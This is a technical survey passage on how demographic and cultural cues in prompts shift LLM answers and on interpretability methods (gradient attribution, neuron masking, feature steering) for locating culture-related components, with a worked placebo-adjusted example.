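Even a well-controlled test of one cue may reveal little about other cues for the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling that an American user is Black or White, and three ways of signalling gender. It started from about 14,000 requests for medical, legal or salary advice, chosen so that the right answer should not depend on the user's race or gender.

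Some prompts included a line with the user's name, such as Tyrone, and others included the line "User is a Black male". A third set began with an earlier conversation by a member of the group. In the fourth set, which signalled only race, the request itself was translated into African American Vernacular English. Each request was combined with many names and conversations, for a total of 14.8 million prompts. The models were Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2.

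For each request, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with it. They then correlated one cue's shifts with another's across requests. Suppose a set of names changes three recommended salaries by $1,000, $0 and −$500, and an explicit label changes them by $2,000, $0 and −$1,000. The correlation is 1 because the two cues shift the salaries in the same directions and proportions, even though the label has twice the effect.

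| Comparison of shifts | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other cue types | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cue types | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different cue types | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue type | 0.98 |

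The last two rows show that names associated with Black and White users changed the answers in almost the same way, while two different cues for Black users often changed them differently. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the models more than which group it signals.

The correlation of 0.98 needs some care, because the comparison prompt had no added line, and part of each shift may come from adding any line about the user. A placebo line with a house number would show how large that part is. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias. If a model lowered every recommended salary by $1,000 more for Black users than for White users, the correlation would still be 1.

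Random variation may explain some of the low figure for dialect, because each request had only one dialect version. The results for names were averaged over 50 names for each combination of race and gender, which removes much of the noise.

Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes directly, and these differed between cues too. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race received more favourable answers. The count was also eight for gender. A study that used only one type of cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise found that average responses correlate strongly across cues, but the differences between groups depend on the cue. More explicit cues produced stronger bias.

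One reason may be that most cues are weak signals. When asked to guess the race of users with Black-associated cues, Llama answered "Black" 99% of the time for explicit labels, 15% for dialect, 5 to 11% for names and under 2% for earlier conversations. A model's guess usually predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to signal did.

Cues also differ in their language. The reading level of the prompt predicted the advice in all nine combinations. OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its advice differed more between dialect and standard English than the other models' advice did. The grammar and vocabulary may have affected its answers without any inference about race.

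A gradient score for "Tyrone" therefore measures the effect of that name in that prompt and cannot stand in for the effect of race.

### Sensitivity and correctness

In the advice experiments, any response to race was a mistake. With cultural questions, the answer often should change, so we need to know whether it changed correctly. A model is sensitive to a cue if the cue changes its answer more than a placebo would. The response is correct if the new answer is right for that culture. In the table of pumpkin answers, model C gets Japan right without being specifically sensitive to Japan, and model B gets France right without responding to anything.

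Testing correctness requires an outside standard, and *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) uses human ratings. It asks 23 models to rate texts from the perspective of a demographic group, then compares their ratings with those of people in that group. Each model also rates the texts without a demographic profile, which shows whether the profile moves its ratings closer to the group's or further away.

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) uses financial rules as the standard. For example, the correct answer to a question about a late loan payment is a penalty that goes to charity under Islamic finance, but late fees with interest under American rules. Each of the 304 questions has four options: a correct and an incorrect Islamic answer, and a correct and an incorrect Western one. The incorrect options cite the same standards in the same tone but misstate what the standards require.

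Two numbers then separate the choice of framework from knowledge of its rules:

$$p_{\text{Islamic}} = P(\text{correct Islamic}) + P(\text{incorrect Islamic}), \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{P(\text{incorrect Islamic})}{p_{\text{Islamic}}}$$

Elbadry and colleagues put 49 cues before the questions and ranked them by how much each raised the share of Islamic answers. The table gives some of the shifts in English, averaged over twelve models.

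| Cue | Change in the share of Islamic answers |
|---|---|
| A request for a Sharia-compliant option | +0.66 |
| A job at an Islamic bank | +0.62 |
| A statement that the user is Muslim | +0.49 |
| A mention of Ramadan fasting or Islamic almsgiving | about +0.30 |
| "I live in Riyadh" | +0.24 |
| A name such as Abdullah | +0.13 |
| The name Muhammad | +0.11 |
| An Arabic Christian name such as Boutros | +0.05 |
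| An Arab name such as Khaled or Tarek | +0.04 |
| An explicitly secular user | −0.11 |

The strongest cue is an instruction, which a model can follow without inferring anything about culture. The names, which do require that inference, had much smaller effects. A neutral phrase of similar length changed the share by 0.024 on average, in no consistent direction, so little of the change measured with the weakest names can be attributed to the names themselves.

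For this reason, one of the study's conclusions seems too strong. Elbadry and colleagues take the effect of Arabic Christian names, 0.05, as evidence that models treat Arab ethnicity as a sign of Islamic finance. But they describe the effect of Khaled and Tarek, 0.04, as indistinguishable from that of a Western placeholder. A difference of 0.01 can't support such different readings.

The next table shows how correctness changed when the user requested a Sharia-compliant option. The error rate is the share of Islamic answers that misstated the rule.

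| Model | Islamic answers, no cue | Islamic answers, with request | Error rate, no cue | Error rate, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.1% | 99.0% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 98.0% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 98.7% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 3.9% | 96.4% | 33.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 8.2% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.3% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 75.3% |

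Gemma chose an Islamic option 96.4% of the time, but only about 41% of its answers were both Islamic and correct. On a test with only one Islamic and one Western option, its adaptation would have looked almost perfect. When Gemma and Qwen chose an Islamic option, they were wrong more often than the 50% expected from picking at random between the two Islamic options.

The apparent rise in their error rates is less certain than the high final level, because without a cue Gemma chose an Islamic option for only about 12 questions and got about 4 of them wrong. Those questions may also have been unusually easy.

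Other results suggest that the errors come from missing knowledge rather than any particular cue. Across eight cues of very different strength, the error rate for the nine smaller models stayed between 52% and 68%. It was also above 50% on separate questions with no Western answer. On questions with no distinct Islamic answer, the same models were right at least 80% of the time.

The models picked from prepared answers and did not write the false rules themselves, which limits what we can conclude about ordinary use. Each question listed its options in one fixed order, and some models strongly preferred certain positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the incorrect options, while the correct Islamic ones came from a collection validated by experts, so differences in style may have influenced some choices.

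If its target is the chosen answer, a gradient score for "Sharia", like the two-option test, can't show whether the cue only pulls the model towards a framework or also helps it pick the right rule. An analyst could use two targets to separate these effects. The logit of the correct Islamic option minus that of the correct Western option measures the pull towards a framework. The logit of the correct Islamic option minus that of the incorrect Islamic option measures whether the cue helps the model pick the right rule.

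An answer that states a correct rule may still be wrong for the user. Conventional and Islamic banking are both legal in Saudi Arabia. When a prompt described a secular or Christian user in the Gulf, the models still leaned somewhat towards Islamic answers. Which framework such a user would want cannot be determined from an answer key.

### Inferring a culture without applying it

Models can also fail to use a cue that they interpret correctly. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with units of measurement, which are standard within each country. They wrote conversations about pictures for users from ten countries. A French user might mention buying a thermometer from the shop Fnac and then ask what temperature it shows, which the model should give in degrees Celsius. In a separate task, the model had to name the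 user's country.

With one implicit cue, the models identified the right country about 80% of the time, and with two, almost always. The share of answers in the right unit started at 30 to 60% without any cues and rose much more slowly. The gap between the two rates narrowed for most models when the user said "I am from France". It closed for the stronger models when the prompt included an instruction to work out the user's background before answering.

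A model that can identify a user's country may therefore not use it when answering, and OLMo's response to dialect shows that a cue can affect answers without the model identifying the group. So asking a model where the user comes from cannot replace measuring the cue's effect on the answer.

Accuracy alone would be misleading here too, because a model that always used Celsius would choose the right temperature unit for nine of the ten countries without responding to any cue. When given no cultural information, the models leaned towards metric units, although their most common guess for the user's country was the United States.

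Miao and colleagues also asked questions with no correct answer, such as whether the time in a picture is afternoon or evening. For these they defined two cue divergence scores for each culture $B$:

$$D_{\text{Expl}}(B) = \Pr\big(y^B_{\text{explicit}} \neq y_{\text{neutral}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{Impl}}(B) = \Pr\big(y^B_{\text{implicit}} \neq y_{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer. The neutral conversation contains phrases such as "an online platform". The implicit version replaces these phrases with local names, and the explicit version instead adds "I am from" and the country. Each score is the share of answers that change when the cue appears.

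| Model | Average implicit score | Average explicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

These scores measure only sensitivity, with no control for the effect of changing the wording. Replacing "an online platform" with the name of any shop might change a few per cent of answers. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrases changed 5 to 14% of answers on two of the medical questions, though with a different model.

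Miao and colleagues suggest that a low score may mean that a model's default already matches the culture. Qwen, a Chinese model, had an explicit score of 1.5% for China and 3.8% for the United States. But each score is based on 132 conversations, so those percentages represent 2 and 5 changed answers. Gemini's results also illustrate the instability, since its lowest explicit score and highest implicit score were both for Brazil. A low score could also mean that the model ignored the cue.

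Another score in the study is the share of the 45 country pairs for which the answers differ. If five countries get "evening" and five get "afternoon", 25 pairs differ, which is 56%. This score is better controlled because every prompt in the comparison contains a cue of the same form, so the effect of merely adding a cue largely cancels out.

### Separating signal from noise

Survey questions have the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers often use models' answers to place them on a map of the world's cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how stable such answers are. They gave twelve models ten questions on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion, and split the variation into three parts:

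- $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation over ten runs of the same prompt.
- $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, which differ in tone and in how they describe the respondent.
- $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers.

Their noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

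The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 scorable combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to that between some countries.

The threshold of 1 is strict because the ratio adds the two noise terms, and the combined size of independent noise is smaller than the sum. If the noise terms are 0.3 and 0.9 and the signal is 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, but the usual formula for independent noise, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.9^2}$, gives 0.95. The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging over many wordings reduces the noise, so a question with a ratio above 1 may still be usable if it is asked in more wordings.

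Nguyen and Ahmad use the term "cultural signal" for the spread between models, none of which received a cultural cue. To study cues, an analyst could keep the two noise terms and replace the signal with the spread of one model's average answers across the countries named in the prompt. The spread across house numbers would serve as a placebo.

Refusals need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under every wording. Counting those refusals as identical answers would have made the model look perfectly stable on two of the questions on which cultures differ most.

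A low ratio doesn't prove that the answers are correct either. Nguyen and Ahmad distinguish reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring the intended thing). A model that answered "orange" for every country and every wording would be perfectly reliable, but its answer for Japan would be wrong.

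## Gradient scores for the neurons that handle culture

Editing a prompt can show that "Japan" changes an answer, but not which parts of the model cause the change. Gradients can help find those parts, because a backward pass yields derivatives for a model's internal values as well as its input. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, used gradients to look for neurons that help models answer questions about culture. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes at each token position. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has about 1.1 million neurons of the kinds they studied.

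### How CULNIG chooses neurons

Their method, CULNIG, starts from a question $x$ with a correct answer $y$. If a neuron has the value $n_i$ at token position $i$, its score there is

$$s_i = n_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n_i}$$

This score is gradient × input applied to a neuron's value instead of an embedding. It estimates how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron's value at that position were set to zero. One backward pass computes the scores for every neuron.

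CULNIG keeps only the highest score across the token positions, $s = \max_i s_i$. It then sums these maxima over a set of questions, giving more weight to those the model answers correctly with high confidence.

The questions come from BLEnD, a multiple-choice test about everyday life in 16 countries. One question is which snack is common among preschool children in the UK, and the options are a cookie, an egg, fruit and jelly. Yamamoto and colleagues used 12,701 questions on food, work and sport to find the neurons, and kept 10,331 questions on education, family and holidays for testing.

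A neuron could score highly on such items because it handles the answer format or responds to any country name. The selection therefore has three steps:

1. Score each neuron on the BLEnD items, then subtract its score on a control version that contains only the answer options and the formatting instructions.
2. Keep the top 1% of neurons in the MLP blocks (the small networks that transform each position separately) and the top 0.2% in the attention blocks.
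3. Remove neurons that are also in the top 1% on a set of simple reading exercises about countries.

In one of these exercises, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back from only one. The model has to name the country where he worked, which requires tracking country names but not knowing about culture.

The control in step 1 removes the whole question, not just its cultural content, so a neuron that helps the model process any question or recall any fact can keep a high score. A question in the same format, such as "What colour is a stop sign?", would be a closer control, like a placebo cue in a test of outputs.

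### What happens without these neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues applied CULNIG to six open-weight models and then masked the chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after masking. CulturalBench is another test of cultural knowledge, CommonsenseQA tests general common sense, and QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests, 20% on CommonsenseQA and 50% on QNLI.

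| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 78.1 → 62.0 | 79.7 → 75.1 | 75.4 → 72.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 81.3 → 69.8 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 71.3 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 70.5 → 36.9 | 76.7 → 52.0 | 64.4 → 48.6 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 78.3 → 57.7 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 89.2 → 85.8 |
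| Falcon 3, 10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 71.7 → 56.8 | 79.7 → 71.9 | 74.6 → 70.3 |

Masking the same number of random neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy by less than 2.5 points on average in every model, so the chosen neurons do matter. In most models they also matter more for culture than for the general tasks. The exception is Llama, which lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA and fell to the level of guessing on QNLI. Yamamoto and colleagues note that some CommonsenseQA questions involve culture, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. That might explain Gemma's small loss, but it is unlikely to explain Llama's 25-point loss.

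Masking also lowered accuracy when the models wrote short answers in each culture's own language instead of answering multiple-choice questions in English. Accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8% for the smaller Gemma and from 43.9% to 20.6% for Llama. The models' predictions of survey answers in different countries got worse in four cases but slightly better for Phi-4 and Falcon.

The cut-offs in step 2 guarantee that the chosen neurons make up less than 1% of the candidates in every model. Relaxing the cut-off gives better evidence that few neurons are involved. When Yamamoto and colleagues took the top 2% of MLP neurons in the smaller Gemma instead of the top 1%, BLEnD accuracy fell by only another 1.5 points, while CommonsenseQA accuracy fell by 3.1. The additional neurons were evidently less specific to culture.

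The choice of questions also affects which neurons CULNIG finds. A second search on the same model used questions about etiquette and selected 7,989 neurons, of which only 1,347 were among the original 8,087. That overlap is far larger than the 57 or so neurons expected by chance, but five in six "culture neurons" still changed with the dataset.

Without the filter in step 3, masking reduced two models' accuracy on the reading exercises from 100% to zero for Llama and 0.1% for Phi-4. With the filter, their accuracy after masking was 96% and 100%. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the filter removes neurons that respond to country names. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so these two models had probably stopped giving valid answers, and the filter may have removed neurons with a more general role.

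They also searched for neurons tied to single countries, keeping those whose scores for one country stood out from their scores for the others. Masking the neurons for Mexico hurt performance on questions about Mexico most, with an average rank of 1.2 among 16 cultures, and Spain came next at 3.8. The effect on related cultures was inconsistent, however. Masking the neurons for China affected Spain most after China itself (3.7), while South Korea ranked near the bottom (10.8).

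Even the highest-scoring neuron for Iran had a positive score on only 38% of the Iranian questions. This fits Yamamoto and colleagues' view that such neurons store pieces of knowledge rather than switching the model into an "Iranian" mode.

Fine-tuning provides some further evidence. Training Gemma on general language tasks lowered its cultural scores when it updated the blocks with the most culture neurons, but hardly lowered them when it updated blocks with none. However, the first group were all MLP blocks from layers 7 to 14 and the second were mostly attention blocks, so block type and depth could also explain the difference.

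### The maximum and the mean

Yamamoto and colleagues tried two other scores on the smaller Gemma. One replaces the maximum over token positions with the mean. The other, which they call "norm", is the dot product of a neuron's incoming weights with the gradient at those weights.

| Score used to choose neurons | BLEnD after masking | CulturalBench after masking |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 64.2 | 78.1 |
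| Random choice | 63.6 | 77.3 |
| Mean | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| "Norm" | 56.5 | 75.1 |
| Maximum | 37.9 | 62.0 |

The two alternatives are nearly the same score. A neuron's value is the dot product of its weights $w$ with its input $x_i$ at each position, so $n_i = w \cdot x_i$. By the chain rule,

$$w \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial w} = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial n_i} = \sum_i s_i$$

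"Norm" is the sum of the token scores, and the mean is that sum divided by the number of tokens. The two scores differ only in how much weight they give long prompts, so their failures count as one finding.

Taking the maximum score across tokens can rank neurons differently from taking the mean. In an invented example with four tokens, neuron A scores 0.6 at "Japan" and −0.2 at each of the other three, while neuron B scores 0.1 at all four. A ranks first by maximum (0.6 against 0.1), but B ranks first by mean (0.1 against 0).

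Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that averaging obscures the signal because not every token carries cultural information. This is plausible, but in theory the sum of a neuron's scores should have predicted the results of masking better than the maximum did. Masking silences a neuron at every position, and the sum is the first-order estimate of that effect. By this estimate, masking neuron A should change nothing, and masking B should lower the probability by 0.4.

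The first-order estimate probably becomes inaccurate when thousands of neurons are set to zero together. Taking the maximum may work because it finds neurons with a large effect somewhere in the prompt, whatever the direction of their effect elsewhere. If so, the model depends on neurons with high CULNIG scores, but those neurons don't necessarily favour the correct answer overall.

The gradients and questions were the same in each case, but masking caused a drop of 26 points or 5, depending on the pooling method. Someone who had tried only the mean might have concluded that Gemma has no distinct culture neurons. The comparison covers only one model, so it is unclear whether the maximum is generally better.

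### From stereotype cues to neurons

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, used integrated gradients to find neurons behind stereotypes about gender, nationality, profession and religion. They first looked for words that act as stereotype cues in a particular model. For example, they prompted the model with "The gender of this gentle person is" and recorded the probability of each group. They computed the entropy $H$ of these probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours one group. For Llama 3.1, the strongest adjectives for gender included "gentle" and "nurturing", and those for nationality included "warmongering" and "tribal".

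They then scored neurons in two directions. The forward score asks which neurons lead the model from a cue to a group:

$$\mathrm{Forward}_j = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\left[\frac{1}{H\big(p(d \mid \alpha h_j)\big)}\right] d\alpha$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's value and $p(d)$ is the probability of group $d$. The backward score instead compares the probabilities that the model gives to the cue words when the same sentence contains "male" and when it contains "female". The formula is the same, except that the target is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. To reduce the bias, Lin and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to a constant.

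Both targets measure how uneven the predictions are, but not which group they favour. The forward target also gives confident predictions much more weight. With two groups, its value is 1.5 for a 60/40 split and 17.9 for a 99/1 split.

As written, the formula changes one neuron at a time, so by completeness the forward score is the change in the target when that neuron goes from zero to its real value. All the neurons belong to the final hidden state, so an analyst could get the exact scores without gradients by recomputing only the logits. Everything the model has inferred from "gentle" passes through this state, so a high score there doesn't show where the model formed the association.

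The method worked well at reducing bias. On WinoBias, a test of pronouns in sentences about occupations, Llama 3.1 favoured the stereotypical pronoun by 25.3 percentage points. The gap fell to 5.1 points with the forward score and 1.0 with the backward score. On BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown", accuracy rose from 54.5% to 66.5% with the forward score and 74.5% with the backward score. Accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 91.2% to about 89%.

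A drop in bias can be misleading, because a model that answered at random would show no bias. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention on 50 random sets of the same number of neurons. On StereoSet, another test of stereotypes, intervening on neurons with high forward scores reduced Llama's bias more than intervening on random ones. It also better preserved the model's preference for meaningful text, except in questions about professions. The scores evidently selected useful neurons, even if the stereotypes do not originate in them.

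### Attention to options from other cultures

White-box measures of culture don't have to use gradients. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied how models process questions about different cultures. In the first version of the study, which introduced a method called CultureScope, they measured the attention from the last token of a BLEnD question to each answer option. They multiplied each attention weight by the vector that the head transmits, because the weight alone doesn't reflect that vector's size.

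Yu and colleagues chose some of the wrong options from particular countries. When Llama 3.1 answered incorrectly, its attention was highest for options from countries with well-resourced languages. This was especially so if the correct answer came from a country with a poorly resourced language, in which case attention to these options was 0.44 standard deviations above the average for the question. Yu and colleagues interpret this as an internal bias towards dominant, Western cultures. The "high-resource" group represents the West poorly, since it includes Algeria, China and Iran, but attention was also higher for options from Europe and North America when countries were grouped by region.

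Llama's answers barely reflected this pattern. It chose the wrong option included to test for the bias 19% of the time, and each of the other wrong options 18% of the time. The figures were 21% and 19% for low-resource countries. Attention to an option is therefore a poor guide to how much that option's culture affects the answer.

### How far a country's name moves the hidden state

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, compared a model's hidden state with and without the name of a country. In one of their 9,261 scenarios, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model has to say what the host should do. Adding the sentence "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" should lead it to suggest opening the present later. They took the hidden state at the point where the answer begins and measured

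$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{none}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

Measuring the shift takes two forward passes and no gradients. The shift was averaged for each of 75 countries and compared with how much naming the country raised the share of answers that followed local norms.

| Model | Correlation, all countries | Correlation, without English-speaking countries |
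|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Naming the United States shifted the internal state least in all three models, which suggests that they default to something close to an American setting when the prompt gives no country. Adding any sentence would shift the state somewhat, but this effect should be similar for all countries and so barely change their ranking.

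The correlations are good evidence that the shift contains information about behaviour. They may partly reflect a common cause, because a country far from the model's default has further to move and more room to improve. They are also based on country averages, so they don't show that a large shift on one question predicts a better answer to it. Like a gradient norm, the shift measures only the size of a change, not its direction.

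A strong response to a country's name can make answers worse. When the prompt contained a false claim about a custom, Llama gave the right advice 28.4% of the time if the prompt didn't name the country, but 17.9% if it did. Arif and colleagues argue that the name makes the claim more credible.

They also intervened on the model to trace the effect of these false claims. Blocking Llama's attention to the claim in every layer raised the share of correct advice from 18% to 58%, and blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 produced 73% of that gain. This is stronger evidence of where the claim acts than a gradient score, because the intervention cuts the route through which the claim influences the answer.

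### Steering cultural features

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu et al., 2026) uses features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Many of these numbers correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature responds to olives and olive oil and is shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

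Khanuja and colleagues recorded each feature's maximum over the tokens of a text, the same pooling that worked for CULNIG. They kept the features that were most informative about which of 22 countries a text described. To steer the model towards Japan, they subtracted the other countries' average features from Japan's, converted the difference back into activations and added it at every layer during generation.

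An experiment on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 compared steering with naming the country in the prompt, as in "I am from Japan". Two language models judged which text reflected the culture better. Steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons and lost 24%. Combining the two methods won 55% against the prompt alone. Results varied by country. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, while for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5.

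These win rates may be too favourable to steering. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the weakest setting whose cultural score beat that of the explicit prompt, which would bias the comparison if they used the same prompts to choose the setting and to measure the win rates. As with GrAInS, changing what a model writes by steering certain features doesn't prove that those features determine its ordinary answers. The results do suggest that the model contains more information about Thailand than it normally uses.

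### Learned masks

Gradient scores estimate which components matter from slopes. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead trained the scores on the task of finding those components. Their method needs pairs of prompts with different answers, such as the pumpkin question about Japan and about France. It gives each component $j$ a score $S_j$, initially zero, and repeats three steps:

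1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values $\alpha_j = \sigma(S_j + c_k)$ between 0 and 1, with $c_k$ chosen so that they add up to $k$. Then run the Japan prompt, but replace a share $1 - \alpha_j$ of each component's activation with its activation from the France prompt.
3. Adjust the scores so that the model is more likely to keep the answer "green".

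Because the budget changes during training, the result is one ranking that should work for both small and large sets of components. Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct errors in that estimate.

The method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task. The next-best entry scored 1.95. In the researchers' own comparison, the method also clearly outperformed gradient × input, integrated gradients and expected gradients. But the benchmark's measure mostly reflects large sets of components, and a set can score higher by making the model's preference stronger than it originally was. On a second measure, which favors small sets that preserve the answer, integrated gradients came close to the method's learned masks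 and beat them for some types of component. A version of the method that more frequently drew small budgets beat integrated gradients on this measure too.

The tasks used to compare learned masks with gradient methods included arithmetic, grammar and science questions, but none concerned culture. Still, the masks differed from the weaker gradient methods mainly in MLP blocks, where CULNIG finds most of its neurons. CULNIG also uses the simple product of value and gradient, so its ranking probably omits some neurons that matter and includes some that don't.

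The masking results still hold, because they measured losses in accuracy directly. The findings about how many neurons handle culture and where they lie are less certain. Training a mask to disrupt answers about culture while preserving answers to other questions might identify a smaller set of neurons, and might avoid the damage to Llama's common sense that came from masking the neurons CULNIG selected.

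## Scoring a cultural cue with prompt gradients: a worked example

Neuron scores help locate the parts of a model that matter for questions about culture. An analyst could use the same derivatives to score the cue itself. However, a search found no published studies that compute gradients on the prompt tokens of national, religious or other cultural cues. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, reported no white-box studies of culture.

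More recent white-box work on related cues has mostly scored parts of the model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) traces words associated with race and ethnicity to individual neurons, and *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) scores the connections between a model's components to find those that contribute to its nationality bias. The closest work on prompt tokens is Liu and colleagues' example, in which "Columbia" and "the South" hinted at a person's politics, but those scores have no sign. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a signed score for a cultural cue would work.

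### One question with three openings

Suppose an analyst gives an open-weight model the question "What colour is a ripe pumpkin? A: orange. B: green. Answer with one letter." The target score $F$ is the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A", so a positive value means the model favours green. The analyst puts one of three short sentences before the question. In the table, the probability of "green" is calculated as if the model could answer only "A" or "B".

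| Opening | Role | $F$ | Probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am at home." | neutral phrase | 0.4 | 60% |
| "I am from Japan." | cultural cue | 1.9 | 87% |
| "I am almost forty." | placebo cue | 1.2 | 77% |

If the tokenizer turns each word into one token, the three prompts have the same length and differ in only two tokens.

The cue's shift is its target score minus the neutral one, $1.9 - 0.4 = 1.5$, which multiplies the odds of "green" by about 4.5. The placebo's shift is 0.8. Mentioning Japan therefore moves the answer by only 0.7 more than mentioning the user's age, which about doubles the odds. This excess is the placebo-adjusted score:

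$$\text{excess} = \big[F(\text{cue}) - F(\text{neutral})\big] - \big[F(\text{placebo}) - F(\text{neutral})\big] = F(\text{cue}) - F(\text{placebo})$$

The neutral prompt cancels out, but it is still worth running because it shows the placebo's effect by itself. An analyst who saw only the 0.7 would not know that an irrelevant sentence had an even larger effect.

The subtraction assumes that the effect of "from Japan" includes the same general reaction to personal details as the placebo's, and that any cultural effect adds to it. One placebo isn't enough to support that assumption. The result also depends on how well the control matches, as it does with the control questions that Yamamoto and colleagues used to select neurons. A better design uses many placebos and subtracts their average effect. If 4 out of 20 placebos shifted the answer by at least 1.5, the formula that Basu and Chakraborty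 use for random token sets would give a p-value of (1 + 4)/(20 + 1), or 0.24, and the shift for Japan would not be unusual.

"Green" has the higher logit in all three cases, so a study that counted changed answers, as the original placebo study did, would record no effect from either sentence. The logit difference is more sensitive, but it also includes any bias toward the letter "B". The analyst should repeat the runs with the two options swapped and average the results.

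The neutral phrase also needs care. Arif and colleagues found that models tend to default to an American setting, so "I am from America" might produce only a small shift even in a model whose answers depend heavily on American customs. Miao and colleagues, who used a Gemini model to write their conversations, warn that even the neutral versions may contain the model's cultural biases.

Some studies make the cue as small as possible. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) used questions from Brazil's national exam, added a single token as the country cue, and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. The resulting shifts were small but systematic, and varied by model and school subject. A placebo token in the same position would show how much of such a shift comes from adding any word.

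### The neutral prompt as baseline

To compute integrated gradients for the cue, the analyst can use the Japan prompt as the input and the neutral prompt as the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies each token's gradients by the change in its embedding between the two prompts. "I", "am", the full stop and every word of the question are the same in both prompts, so they score exactly zero, however large their gradients.

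By completeness, the two remaining tokens must share the whole change of 1.5. The cue-level score is their sum:

$$S_{\text{cue}} = \sum_{t \in \text{cue}} s_t = F(\text{cue}) - F(\text{neutral}) = 1.5$$

But the analyst already had this number from two forward passes. The gradients add only a split within the cue, such as 0.2 for "from" and 1.3 for "Japan".

That split is hard to use. Along the path, "at" turns into "from" while "home" turns into "Japan", so the gradients are computed at points that mix both changes. Changing one word at a time would produce odd sentences, "I am from home" and "I am at Japan", and the oddness itself might affect the model's output. So for a short phrase, only the total is worth reporting.

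The zeros are also easy to misread. "Pumpkin" scores zero because it is the same in both prompts, though the model certainly needs the word to answer. The zeros do help by removing some of the method's own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* gives an example in which IG tends to score full stops higher than commas. Here, a full stop that appears in both prompts scores zero.

Dividing up the total is more useful when several details change at once, as in a user profile. Miglani and colleagues do this without gradients. Their prompt introduces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to list his interests. They treated the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as five features, each with natural replacements such as another city or first name, and estimated Shapley values for three possible interests, two of which appear here.

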